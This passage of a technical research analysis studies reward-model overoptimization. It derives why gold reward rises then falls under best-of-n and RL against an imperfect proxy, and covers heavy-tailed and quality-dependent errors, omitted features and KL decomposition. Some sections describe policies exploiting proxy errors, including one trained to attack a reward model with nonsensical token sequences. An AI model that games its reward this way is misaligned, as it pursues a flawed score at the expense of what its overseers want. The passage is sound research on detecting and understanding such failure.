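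Kwa and colleagues did produce the effect with PPO by building a heavy-tailed error. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a reward model's score plus a term based on the count of "the", with the KL penalty adjusted towards a target. Midway through training, the responses were readable but used "the" unusually often. Later they were mostly "the", and the proxy reward passed 10⁹. This shows that training can reach an extreme error when small steps lead towards it. But the error isn't independent of quality, because a response full of "the" is bad.

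Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran newer experiments with the same limitation in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a smaller proxy and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. To make the tails heavier, they raised the absolute value of each proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. The gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty. It usually rose and levelled off under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of individual responses.

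Raising rewards to a power doesn't change how the proxy ranks responses, so best-of-n would have picked the same ones. The collapse must therefore come from how strongly training favored the top-ranked responses, and from those responses being worse. All runs also used the same penalty coefficient. The power makes every reward above 1 larger, so the same coefficient restrains the policy less. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL distance, so using it as the penalty restrains the policy more. Part of the contrast may therefore just reflect how far each policy moved.

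Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy to attack a reward model directly with token sequences, which can score highly without making sense. The target reward kept rising under a KL penalty, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. Extreme rewards again went to bad responses, this time because of weaknesses in the reward model itself.

In their theory, if the chance of a proxy reward above x shrinks like e^(−x^θ), the proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ), so best-of-n avoids the runaway proxy rewards that are possible under a KL limit. This bound applies only to the proxy reward. When θ is below 1, the tail is subexponential, and if an independent error causes it, the gold reward still returns to its starting value by Theorem 5.

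### Measured tails

If the error is independent of the gold reward, its tail can't be much heavier than the proxy reward's, because a large error combined with an ordinary gold reward gives a large proxy reward. Researchers can therefore test for heavy-tailed independent errors using only proxy rewards.

Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the 7-billion-parameter model's rewards were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's rewards were also roughly normal, but the larger model's had a somewhat heavier tail that was hard to classify. They consider the chat responses more relevant because no one starts training from random text.

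Samples of this size can't show what happens beyond the top 1 in 16,000 or so. To look further, Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that maximized the 7-billion-parameter reward model's score. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain about 0.02 in reward. This is the opposite of what Theorem 1 requires, although a stronger search might find higher rewards.

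Later measurements mostly agree. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to make the tails heavier artificially. Li and colleagues found that the upper tails for partial mathematics solutions were close to normal.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated a tail index for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. They scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. Rewards bounded in this way can't be heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense, so the two findings are compatible.

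The theory for heavy-tailed errors is also incomplete. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-regularized learning with an imperfect reward, but assumes light-tailed noise.

### Why independence can't explain the fitted decline

According to Kwa and colleagues, light tails and independence together prevent overoptimization. They note that open reward models appear to be light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization, and they conclude that the error must depend on quality. In a footnote, they allow that stronger searches might instead reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors.

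The bonus example shows that a light-tailed independent error can still cause a temporary decline, so this argument needs one more step. Gao and colleagues' proxy curves provide it, and they are also evidence against heavy-tailed errors at OpenAI. If the gold reward is normal, an independent error can lower it only where the proxy's density starts to fall less steeply. Best-of-n would then find much higher proxy rewards as n grows. With the Student-t error, the average proxy reward would be about 14 at n = 1,000 and 55 at n = 60,000. In the bonus example, it would jump from 3 at n = 100 to over 11 at n = 10,000. The measured proxy rewards instead grew roughly in proportion to d, with a slight downward bend.

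By a theorem of Cramér's, if the sum of two independent variables is exactly normal, then both variables are normal. So if the proxy reward were exactly normal, the gold reward and the error would be too, and the gold reward would be a fixed fraction k of the proxy reward at every level, with no peak. Real proxy rewards are only roughly normal, and the published curves are averages over many prompts, so unusual errors on a few prompts could go unnoticed. But an independent error can at most cancel the gains on those prompts, so a few of them couldn't lower the whole curve by much.

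It is unrealistic to assume that a reward model's error is independent of quality. In the discussion under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a reply to another question concedes that this assumption is "required and pretty unrealistic" and that there is no obvious way to weaken it. Even if the error averages zero at every level of quality, the gold reward can still return to its starting value. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors may have features that the proxy rewards and the gold standard penalizes, in which case selecting for error would also select for low quality.

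## Deriving the decline from errors that depend on quality

If the error can depend on quality, the highest-ranked responses can be worse than the reference policy's average, and almost any curve is possible. A derivation therefore has to specify how the gold reward changes with the proxy's ranking. For best-of-n, specifying the conditional gold curve is enough.

### From the conditional gold curve to best-of-n

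Let g(u) be the average gold reward of the reference policy's responses at proxy quantile u. Best-of-n chooses a response at quantile u with density n u^(n−1), so its average gold reward is

R(n) = ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) g(u) du.

The formula requires no assumption about the error. It also holds for an average over prompts, provided g(u) averages the individual prompts' curves at the same quantile.

For large n, the chosen response is in the top 5/n of responses more than 99% of the time. At n = 1,000, the gold reward therefore depends almost entirely on the top 0.5%.

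If g is smooth up to and including u = 1, then R(n) is close to g(1) − g′(1)/n for large n, where g′ is the slope of g. The gap between R(n) and its final value g(1) shrinks by a factor of e with each nat of KL distance, so the curve soon levels off. The fitted law d(α − βd) never levels off, so to produce it, g must keep changing arbitrarily far into the tail, from the top 1 in 1,000 to the top 1 in a million and beyond.

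### A parabola that gives the fitted law

The normal score z of a response is the value that has the same quantile in a standard normal distribution as the response has by proxy reward. For example, the top 2.3% of responses have z above 2. Suppose the average gold reward at normal score z is

g = az − bz² + b,

with a and b positive. The final b sets the reference policy's average gold reward to zero, because z² averages 1.

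If the proxy reward is normally distributed, exponential tilting moves the average of z from 0 to some t and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL distance is t²/2, so t = √2 d. The average of z² becomes 1 + t², and the gold reward is

R = at − bt² = √2 a d − 2b d².

This is exactly d(α − βd), with α = √2 a and β = 2b.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it needs no assumption about the distribution of proxy rewards. At n = 1,000, the largest of n standard normal draws averages 3.24 and its square averages 10.63. Best-of-n therefore earns 3.24a − 9.63b, while tilting earns 3.44a − 11.82b at the same KL distance. Best-of-n gains a little less from the first term and loses a little less to the second. With a = 0.707 and b = 0.1, which correspond to α = 1 and β = 0.2, the two methods compare as follows:

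| n | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1.18 | 1.90 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| Tilting, d(1 − 0.2d) | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| Best-of-n | 0.92 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.29 |

The best-of-n curve peaks near n = 3,000, at a KL divergence of 7.0 nats instead of 6.25. The fitted form still matches it closely, with d(0.995 − 0.186d) staying within 0.01 of the curve from n = 2 to n = 60,000.

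A slight curve in the parabola is enough to produce the fitted decline. In this example, g rises to a peak of 1.35 at z = 3.54, a value that only 1 response in 4,900 exceeds. At the cutoff for the top 1 in 100,000 responses, g has fallen only to 1.30. A proxy can therefore rank nearly all responses in a sensible order and still produce the decline.

### How much the parabola explains

This explains little about the law, since it replaces one two-parameter formula with another. The values of R(n) at every n determine g, so we could "derive" any best-of-n curve by choosing a suitable g. Close to the origin, we don't even need to choose a parabola. For any smooth g and a normal proxy, we can expand the gold reward under tilting in powers of d, and the first two terms are d(α − βd).

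The formula becomes informative at larger distances, where the later terms could matter. Adding the small cubic term 0.003(z³ − 3z) to g would raise the gold reward by 0.08 at n = 1,000 and by 0.20 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues extended their curves to 60,000 samples and found that the law still held, which in effect showed that the cubic part of g is small.

The parabola also lets researchers estimate α and β from the reference policy's own responses, without optimizing anything. α is √2 times the covariance between gold reward and z, and β is minus the covariance between gold reward and z². The estimate of β needs care because z² is as large for the worst-ranked responses as for the best-ranked ones. If g isn't a parabola over its whole range, errors among the worst-ranked responses would distort the estimate, even though best-of-n almost never returns those responses.

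The bend in g still needs an explanation. One possibility is that the proxy extends a trend too far. Suppose longer answers are better up to a point, but the proxy, trained mostly on answers of moderate length, has learned that each extra sentence adds a fixed amount of quality. If lengths are normally distributed and true quality is a downward parabola in length, this gives exactly the g above. The error then grows with the square of the excess length, so it is largest for responses that have become bad. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' interpretation of β as the effect of reaching responses unlike those the proxy learned from, but nobody has shown that real reward errors follow a parabola.

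### When there is only one peak

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem states that the gold reward under best-of-n can turn at most once, but a counterexample has already shown that this is too strong. The proof misapplies a classical result about sign changes. By that result, if we average a fixed function of u with weights such as n u^(n−1), the average changes sign no more often as n varies than the function does as u varies. Khalaf and colleagues apply it to the gold reward multiplied by the rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with n. That rate depends on n, so the function isn't fixed.

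This can be repaired if g has at most one turn, as the parabola in z does. If g rises and then falls, the signs of g(u) − c for any constant c follow the sequence negative, positive, negative, or part of it. The sign-change result applies to this fixed function, so R(n) − c changes sign at most twice, and if it changes twice, the signs come in the same order. A curve with two turns always has a dip, and for a c just above the bottom of the dip, R(n) − c would go from positive to negative and back to positive. The result rules out that order, so R(n) has at most one turn. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a g that falls and then rises.

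The theorem comes with a classification into four patterns, based on the slope of g at its two ends:

| Slope at u = 0 | Slope at u = 1 | Predicted gold reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Rises throughout |
| Positive | Negative | Rises, then falls ("reward hacking") |
| Negative | Positive | Falls, then rises ("reward grokking") |
| Negative | Negative | Falls throughout |

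The slope at u = 1 determines the direction of the curve at very large n, but the rest of the classification is unreliable, even for simple functions. With g(u) = 0.4042u − 0.6792u² + 0.3333u³, both end slopes are positive (0.40 and 0.05), so under the classification the gold reward should rise throughout. Instead, it rises from 0.0590 at n = 1 to 0.0632 at n = 2, falls to 0.0573 at n = 20, and then climbs towards 0.0583.

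Comparing best-of-2 with a single random response is a better test of whether gold reward initially rises or falls than the slope at u = 0. That slope would govern values of n close to zero, but best-of-n starts at n = 1, where all quantiles have equal weight. For g(u) = 0.5 + u − 1.5u², the classification predicts a rise followed by a fall, but the gold reward drops from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.42 at n = 2.

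### The equation for the peak

Differentiating n u^(n−1) with respect to n gives the condition that Khalaf and colleagues derive for the peak:

∫₀¹ g(u)(1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above the quantile e^(−1/n), which is roughly the top 1/n of responses, and negative below it. Increasing n therefore moves weight from responses below this quantile to those above it. At the peak, the gold reward gained above the quantile equals the gold reward lost below it.

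The condition is simpler for exponential tilting. The gold reward peaks when its covariance with the proxy reward under the tilted policy is zero. In the parabola example, this covariance is a − 2bt, which is zero at t = 3.54. This corresponds to d = 2.5, where the fitted law also peaks.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, solves the equation numerically using responses with both proxy and gold scores. It can therefore locate a peak already present in the data, but can't predict one from the proxy alone. If the curve turns more than once, the solution may be a minimum instead of a peak.

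The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of samples to one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. Its density at quantile u is (μu + 1)e^(μ(u−1)), which replaces n u^(n−1) in the integral. For proxy rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson's KL distance is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's at the same average proxy reward. This near-equality depends on the uniform distribution, because Best-of-Poisson uses only ranks, while tilting a normal proxy reward also uses the distances between scores.

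To illustrate the peak, Khalaf and colleagues use a conditional gold curve proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which is highest at the top 7.7% of responses. Under best-of-n it gives a gold reward proportional to

n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)),

which is highest at n = 12 and n = 13, about 1.6 nats from the reference policy. It is back at its starting value at n = 156, or 4.1 nats, and then levels off. The fitted law would return to the start at four times the peak's KL distance, about 6.4 nats, and keep falling. This toy model has the rise and the fall, but its g is smooth up to u = 1, so it can't have the fitted tail.

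### Two experiments with measured curves

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the gold reward. To create the proxy, they reversed the order of the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries and left the rest unchanged. Under best-of-n, the gold reward rose and then fell as n increased, because the reversal builds in the decline.

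When the reversal covers only 5%, the integral gives a small decline. The chosen summary's average percentile by true reward peaks at 96.3 near n = 50 and falls only to 95.1 at n = 1,000. Khalaf and colleagues instead plotted the probability that the chosen summary beats a random one by at least 10%, and this probability fell more visibly. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature raised it by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards.

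The second experiment is better evidence because it used trained proxies. Khalaf and colleagues used 800 prompts from data published by Coste and colleagues, which has 12,600 responses per prompt and scores from a gold reward model. They trained proxies of 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

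In some runs the gold reward showed the usual rise and then fall, more often with noisy labels and with less data. In others it fell from the first increase in n. In a few runs with noisy labels it fell or stayed flat up to moderate n and then rose.

The runs that fell immediately matter most here because an error independent of quality couldn't have produced them. The proxies were small and their labels were noisy, so the result is weaker evidence about larger reward models. A single-peaked formula also can't capture the late upturns, whose cause Khalaf and colleagues leave open.

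### Noise that varies with quality

An error can depend on quality even if it averages zero at every quality level. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote to show that independence can't simply be weakened to unbiasedness. The gold reward V is a standard normal. If V lies between −1 and 1, the proxy reward is V plus a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise, it equals V. The error is light-tailed and unbiased, and only its spread varies with quality.

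As t rises, the average gold reward of responses with proxy reward above t goes to 1, not the 0 given in the footnote. Very high proxy rewards come almost entirely from noisy responses, and a noisy response with V = 1 can pass the threshold with an error one point smaller than one with V = 0 needs. This makes it 2.9 times as likely to pass at t = 4 and about 138 times as likely at t = 20. As t keeps rising, nearly all the responses that pass have V near 1, the upper edge of the noisy band.

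The first row of the table gives the result of numerical integration for several thresholds. The second row differs only in the noisy band, which covers gold rewards from −2 to −1.

| Average gold reward for proxy reward above t = | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise between −1 and 1 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Noise between −2 and −1 | 1.26 | 1.57 | 0.53 | −0.97 | −1.26 | −1.22 | −1 |

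In the original example, the gold reward peaks near t = 1, falls to a minimum of 0.31 near t = 3.5, and then recovers slowly. About 3% of responses pass the threshold at the minimum, but only 1 in 2.3 million passes at t = 10, so an experiment of ordinary size would show the fall and perhaps the start of the recovery. Kwa and colleagues' broader point still holds after the correction, because the gold reward stays bounded, whereas with an independent normal error it would grow without limit.

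Moving the noise to poor responses produces overoptimization. The gold reward rises to about 1.6 at the top 3% of responses, then falls to almost −1 by the top 1 in 1,800. Unbiased, light-tailed errors can therefore take the gold reward far below its starting value. How the gold reward changes as the threshold rises depends on which responses have the most variable errors.

However, noise of this kind is visible in the proxy reward. In the second example, the proxy reward that marks the cutoff rises from 3.6 for the top 1 in 1,000 to 6.0 for the top 1 in 60,000, an increase of more than 60%, while d grows by only 30%. Gao and colleagues' proxy curves instead bent slightly downwards over the same range. A change in the average error, as in the parabola, is easier to reconcile with their data because the proxy reward can remain normally distributed.

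### Accounts based on dependence

Dependence doesn't always cause a decline. Majka and El-Mhamdi let the gold reward and the error be jointly normal, with variances A and B and covariance C. The average gold reward above a high proxy threshold m is then close to

m(A + C)/(A + B + 2C).

This is a straight line in the proxy reward, so it has no peak. It slopes upwards whenever the gold reward varies more than the error, which is the case they study. A curve can rise and then decline only if quality and error are related in a way that a covariance doesn't capture.

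Majka and El-Mhamdi also conclude that a negative covariance helps, because it raises the gold reward at a given proxy reward. With A = 1 and B = 0.5, the gold reward per point of proxy reward is 1.0 for C = −0.5 and 0.6 for C = 0.5. The order reverses when the gold reward is measured against d. Under tilting, the gold reward rises by √2(A + C)/√(A + B + 2C) per unit of d, which is 1.00 for C = −0.5 and 1.34 for C = 0.5. A negative covariance narrows the range of proxy rewards, so reaching a given proxy reward requires moving further from the reference policy.

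The gold reward does decline in Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case. The gold reward G follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the chance that the error exceeds x is exp(−G((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)) for x above η, so good responses rarely have large errors. Averaged over G, the error has a power-law tail proportional to 1/x^(b−1). They prove that the average gold reward above a threshold m goes to zero like (η/m)^(b−1), and point out that it falls faster when b is larger, which makes the tail lighter.

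The choice of horizontal axis also explains this surprising result. The fraction of responses above the threshold m is itself close to (η/m)^(b−1). If we keep the top 1 in 1,000 responses, the average gold reward is about 0.001 for every b. At equal selectivity, the weight of the tail therefore makes no difference to leading order. The gold reward levels off at zero instead of following the fitted law.

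El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the loss can be unlimited even if the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of quality. In their construction, the gold reward is never positive and has density e^g for g ≤ 0. The error at gold reward g has a power-law density that falls like x^(−β_g), where

β_g = 4 + 1/(1 − g).

The exponent is 5 for the best responses and approaches 4 for the worst, so errors on worse responses have slightly heavier tails. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the average gold reward goes to minus infinity.

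The gold reward falls very slowly. For a huge proxy reward x, the most likely gold reward is near 1 − √(ln x), because bad responses are rarer but have heavier-tailed errors. Reaching −9 requires x = e¹⁰⁰ and a KL distance of more than 300 nats. At such distances the gold reward falls roughly as −0.58d, whereas the decline in the fitted law grows with d². The construction also needs a heavy-tailed proxy reward, which measured reward models don't appear to have. It proves that the gold reward has no general lower limit, but it probably doesn't describe the published curves.

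A simulation in the same paper shows how a proxy's error can come to depend on quality without being designed to. An algorithm recommends content, a simulated user asks for more or less of something, and past recommendations shift the user's preferences. The proxy and the gold reward use the same formula for satisfaction, except that the proxy underestimates how strongly the user's habits form. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the two had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting had a gold reward of about 56,500, but the setting with the highest proxy reward had a gold reward of 986. A single wrong parameter caused this gap because its effect on satisfaction was largest for settings that exploited it. The example reports only the end point of selection, so it doesn't show how gold reward changes as selection gets stronger.

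### Features the proxy leaves out

A proxy's error can also depend on quality because the proxy ignores part of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes, such as the ad revenue and the diversity of a recommendation feed. True utility increases with every attribute, but the proxy covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once.

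Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one weren't, the agent could lower it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and raise the proxy further.

In their example, a feed has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the feed starts with 1 for each of these two and 7 for each of the others, so true utility is 16. If p is the proxy's value and the omitted attributes stay equal, true utility along the limit is

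p + √(200 − p²).

It rises to 20 at p = 10, where all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1 once the omitted attributes reach zero.

The gold curve bends here because giving up some of the omitted attributes does little harm while they are plentiful, but each further exchange does more. If the proxy reward rises in proportion to d, any smooth trade-off of this kind gives αd − βd² to second order. This approximation doesn't hold as far as the peak. The parabola that fits the example at its start peaks at p = 13.8, while the true peak is at p = 10. An omitted attribute can therefore explain a rise and an accelerating fall, but the formula is exact only if the trade-off is quadratic.

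Under the second theorem, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided the omitted attributes can go low enough. The theorem assumes that, for every utility level, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. The feed example doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does. The theorem needs a cost function that rises with every attribute, but the example's cost function squares the attributes, and the square of a negative number falls as the number rises towards zero. The proxy's best state in the example leaves the omitted attributes at zero, so true utility can't end below 14.1.

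In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth makes two objections to the condition. First, the condition rules out any utility function with a lowest value, although proxies can fail even when harm is limited. A fixed gold reward model has a lowest score, so the theorem doesn't cover experiments like those of Gao and colleagues. Second, the condition doesn't guarantee that optimization leaves things worse than before.

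Neth's example has two features, x and y, with true utility x + y, a resource limit of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and a proxy that counts only x. Maximizing the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, where utility is 4.25. Utility therefore falls overall if the agent starts at x = y = 3, where it is 6, but rises if the agent starts at x = y = 2, where it is 4. If the agent uses up its spare resources before sacrificing y, utility peaks at 6.6 in the first case and 6.0 in the second, then falls to 4.25.

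Neth therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves true utility lower than it was at the start. The condition covers bounded utilities and depends only on the ranking of states. For best-of-n, it corresponds to a conditional gold curve that ends below the reference policy's average.

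Even proxies that respond to every attribute can lead to the worst outcome in the limit, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which some do. The paper also considers a finite set of states where the proxy agrees with true value on all but a fraction. If true value isn't constant and no state is perfect, a single misjudged state is enough to lead to the worst outcome. In the paper's example, a railway junction has four possible switch settings. The proxy assigns the right value to three but the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide.

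These results all describe the end of optimization. Neth stresses that predicting how fast the decline comes requires further assumptions about the path. If all responses are equally likely and the proxy wrongly scores one of them highest, best-of-n has a 63% chance of finding that response once n equals the number of possible responses. For free text, the number of possible responses is far larger than the 60,000 samples that experiments have reached. A decline that begins at a few thousand samples requires errors across a substantial part of the upper tail, such as the top 1 in 5,000 in the parabola example.

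## Explaining the different curve under reinforcement learning

If the average gold reward is a parabola in the normal score, it follows d(α − βd) exactly under exponential tilting and closely under best-of-n. Tilting is also the exact solution of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, so the same law should hold there. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward under reinforcement learning followed d(α − β ln d) instead, and it rose and fell over a much larger KL distance. PPO probably doesn't produce the tilted policy, in which case a derivation has to account for the effect of the extra KL distance.

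### Best-of-n and tilting at equal KL distance

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any other policy π falls short of the tilted policy on the penalized objective by exactly λ KL(π ‖ tilted). If both policies are equally far from the reference policy, their penalties cancel, and

KL(π ‖ tilted) = (difference in average proxy reward)/λ.

For a normal proxy at n = 1,000, best-of-n raises the proxy score by 3.24 standard deviations and tilting raises it by 3.44, with 1/λ = 3.44. Best-of-n is therefore 0.67 nats from the tilted policy, while both are 5.9 nats from the reference policy. At n = 60,000, best-of-n is about 0.9 nats from the tilted policy.

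Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) use a similar relation in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* to show that the two methods become equivalent for long responses. They assume that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. It proves that the KL gap per token goes to zero as responses lengthen, provided n grows exponentially with length. The total gap can still grow slowly, as it does for the normal proxy.

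The same paper finds that the two policies coincide exactly for only one family of continuous reward distributions, those where the reward has a maximum and the shortfall from it is exponentially distributed. Best-of-n then matches some tilted policy at every n, so the gold curves coincide too, whatever the reward errors are.

Mroueh gives a bound for finite n. For rewards between −M and M and n = e^Δ, the KL distance from best-of-n to the tilted policy at distance Δ is at most

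√(2π) (M/λ)(e^(2M/λ) − 1) e^(−Δ/2).

The last factor shrinks as Δ grows, but λ has to fall too. Tilting can't move a policy further than 2M/λ nats, so 2M/λ is at least Δ and the whole bound is at least √(2π) Δ sinh(Δ/2). This minimum is 1.3 nats at Δ = 1 and 151 nats at Δ = 6, so the bound doesn't show that the policies are close at the distances experiments cover.

The two methods can also differ at small n. In an example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), best-of-n differs substantially from the tilted policy until n is about 50. But Aouad and colleagues found little difference when they applied both methods to the same pools of 8,192 responses per prompt. Their formula for the height of the gold peak fitted both about equally well, with R² values that differed by at most 0.01 in each setting. They computed the tilted policy by reweighting the responses in each pool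 and left training a policy to future work.

### Splitting the KL distance

Best-of-n and tilting both reweight responses by proxy reward alone, so two responses with the same score keep their relative probabilities, apart from any effect of tie-breaking. Training a policy can change those relative probabilities.

We can describe any policy as choosing a score s with probability p(s), and then a response with that score. The logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) is then a sum of two logarithms, and averaging it gives the chain rule:

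KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(p ‖ p₀) + Σ p(s) KL(π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s)).

The first term, the score part, measures how far the distribution of proxy rewards has moved. The second, the within-score part, measures how much the policy has changed the relative probabilities of responses with equal scores. Real scores are nearly all distinct, so in practice s has to be a narrow band of scores. The within-score part is zero for tilting and best-of-n.

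Suppose a prompt has four equally likely responses. A and B have a proxy reward of 1, and C and D have 0. A has a gold reward of 1, and the other three have 0. Tilting the policy until its average proxy reward is 0.9 gives A and B 45% each, with a KL distance of 0.368 nats and an average gold reward of 0.45. Another policy gives A 81%, B 9%, C 9% and D 1%. Its average proxy reward is also 0.9, but its KL distance is 0.736 nats and its average gold reward is 0.81. Swapping the probabilities of A and B in this second policy would leave the proxy reward and KL distance unchanged but reduce the gold reward to 0.09.

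Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty, so the objective didn't discourage such changes. Training can also cause them systematically. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy-gradient training with exact gradients and very small steps. In the simplest version of its model, each response has its own adjustable log-weight, which grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage (its proxy reward minus the policy's current average). If two responses have the same above-average score, the log-weight of the likelier one therefore grows faster.

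For example, suppose A and B have a proxy reward of 1 and C has a proxy reward of 0, with starting probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. Tilting would keep A twice as likely as B. Under the growth rule, A has 84% and B has 14% by the time C has fallen to 2%, so A is six times as likely as B. The KL distance is then 0.51 nats, of which 0.09 is within-score.

Language models can drift much further than this. When Raychev and colleagues examined stories from one of their trained policies at its peak, 94% began with the same line. If the starting model wrote such a line once in 1,000 stories, this change alone would account for 6.3 nats, more than the total for best-of-1,000. All of it would be within-score if the line didn't affect the reward model's score.

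Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Repeated small changes in the same direction produce this pattern. If each step went in an independent random direction, the squares of the changes would add up, and KL distance would grow in proportion to the steps. Most of the extra distance is therefore more likely to come from steady drift than from sampling noise.

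### How the extra distance stretches the curve

Suppose first that within-score changes have no effect on quality. The gold reward then depends only on the score part K_s, and we can reuse the earlier example, √K_s − 0.2K_s, which peaks at 1.25 when K_s is 6.25 nats.

If the score part is always one eighth of the total KL distance, the peak moves to 50 nats and keeps its height. The curve becomes d(0.354 − 0.025d), which still has the best-of-n form, because wasting a constant share of the KL distance changes the coefficients but doesn't introduce a logarithm.

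Averaging over prompts doesn't produce one either. If each prompt's curve is a parabola in d, and its own distance is a fixed multiple of the overall d, the average is also a parabola in d.

To get the logarithmic law, the score part's share has to shrink during training. For a logarithmic curve with the same peak, at 50 nats and 1.25, the required shares are:

| Total KL distance (nats) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
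|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score part (nats) | 0.35 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Share of total | 35% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 12.5% | 10% | 8% |

The score part here grows roughly as the 0.73 power of the total. This is a plausible pattern, since a policy could keep drifting in style while improvements in score become harder to find. (Below about 0.005 nats the required score part exceeds the total, because of the law's infinite slope at zero.)

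However, the pattern also implies a growth rate for the proxy reward. For a normal proxy whose scores shift without changing their spread, the average proxy reward is √2 times the square root of the score part. It would therefore grow like d^0.73, and doubling d would multiply it by 1.66. Gao and colleagues report that the proxy reward under reinforcement learning eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, which is closer to what a constant share would produce. Stretching alone could explain the logarithm only if the curves bent more than "roughly linear" suggests.

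The runs with a KL penalty are further evidence against pure stretching. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance, as expected if it reduces within-score drift. But the penalty acted like early stopping on the gold reward, leaving its curve against KL distance unchanged. Under pure stretching, the gold reward should also have risen faster and peaked earlier. The early-stopping result may depend on the training settings.

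### When quality changes at a given score

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward removes the KL axis, along with any stretching of it. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike in this plot, so stretching probably accounts for a large part of the difference between the fitted curves. But reinforcement learning still needs a higher proxy reward early on to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, and it later peaks at a higher gold reward.

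Stretching can't raise a peak. A different distribution of scores can't raise it by much in the parabola example either, because best-of-n already reaches 1.33 and no mixture of scores can exceed 1.35. Reinforcement learning could reach a higher peak by optimizing some prompts further than others, whereas best-of-n uses the same n for every prompt. If it doesn't do this, a clearly higher peak means that the trained policy's responses are better than the reference policy's responses with the same scores.

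The within-score part of the KL distance is large enough to allow such changes. The square-root bound on reward gains applies separately at each score, so within-score changes can raise or lower the average gold reward by at most √2 σ times the square root of the within-score part, where σ is the spread of gold rewards among responses with the same score. In the parabola example with a total gold variance of 1, σ is 0.69. At 50 nats, of which 43.75 are within-score, the limit is about 6.5 in either direction, five times the height of the peak. The direction depends on what the training changes, which the KL distance doesn't measure.

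Shang and colleagues' analysis suggests one reason for a higher peak under reinforcement learning. They prove that wrong proxy rewards for responses the reference policy very rarely produces hardly affect policy-gradient training, even when the gradients are exact. Best-of-60,000 regularly finds responses that occur once in 60,000 samples, so it is more exposed to rare errors. But the guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, and nobody has tested whether this difference explains the gap in Gao and colleagues' plot.

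### Whether the data identify a logarithm

Under the best-of-n law, the gold reward per unit of distance, R/d, falls by β for every unit increase in d. Under the logarithmic law, it falls by 0.69β every time d doubles. The power law that Gao and colleagues also tried behaves almost like the logarithmic law for small γ, because d^γ is close to 1 + γ ln d when γ ln d is small.

The table compares four formulas with the same peak. The stretched parabola is 0.60d^0.73 − 0.072d^1.46, which results if the score part is exactly proportional to the 0.73 power of the total.

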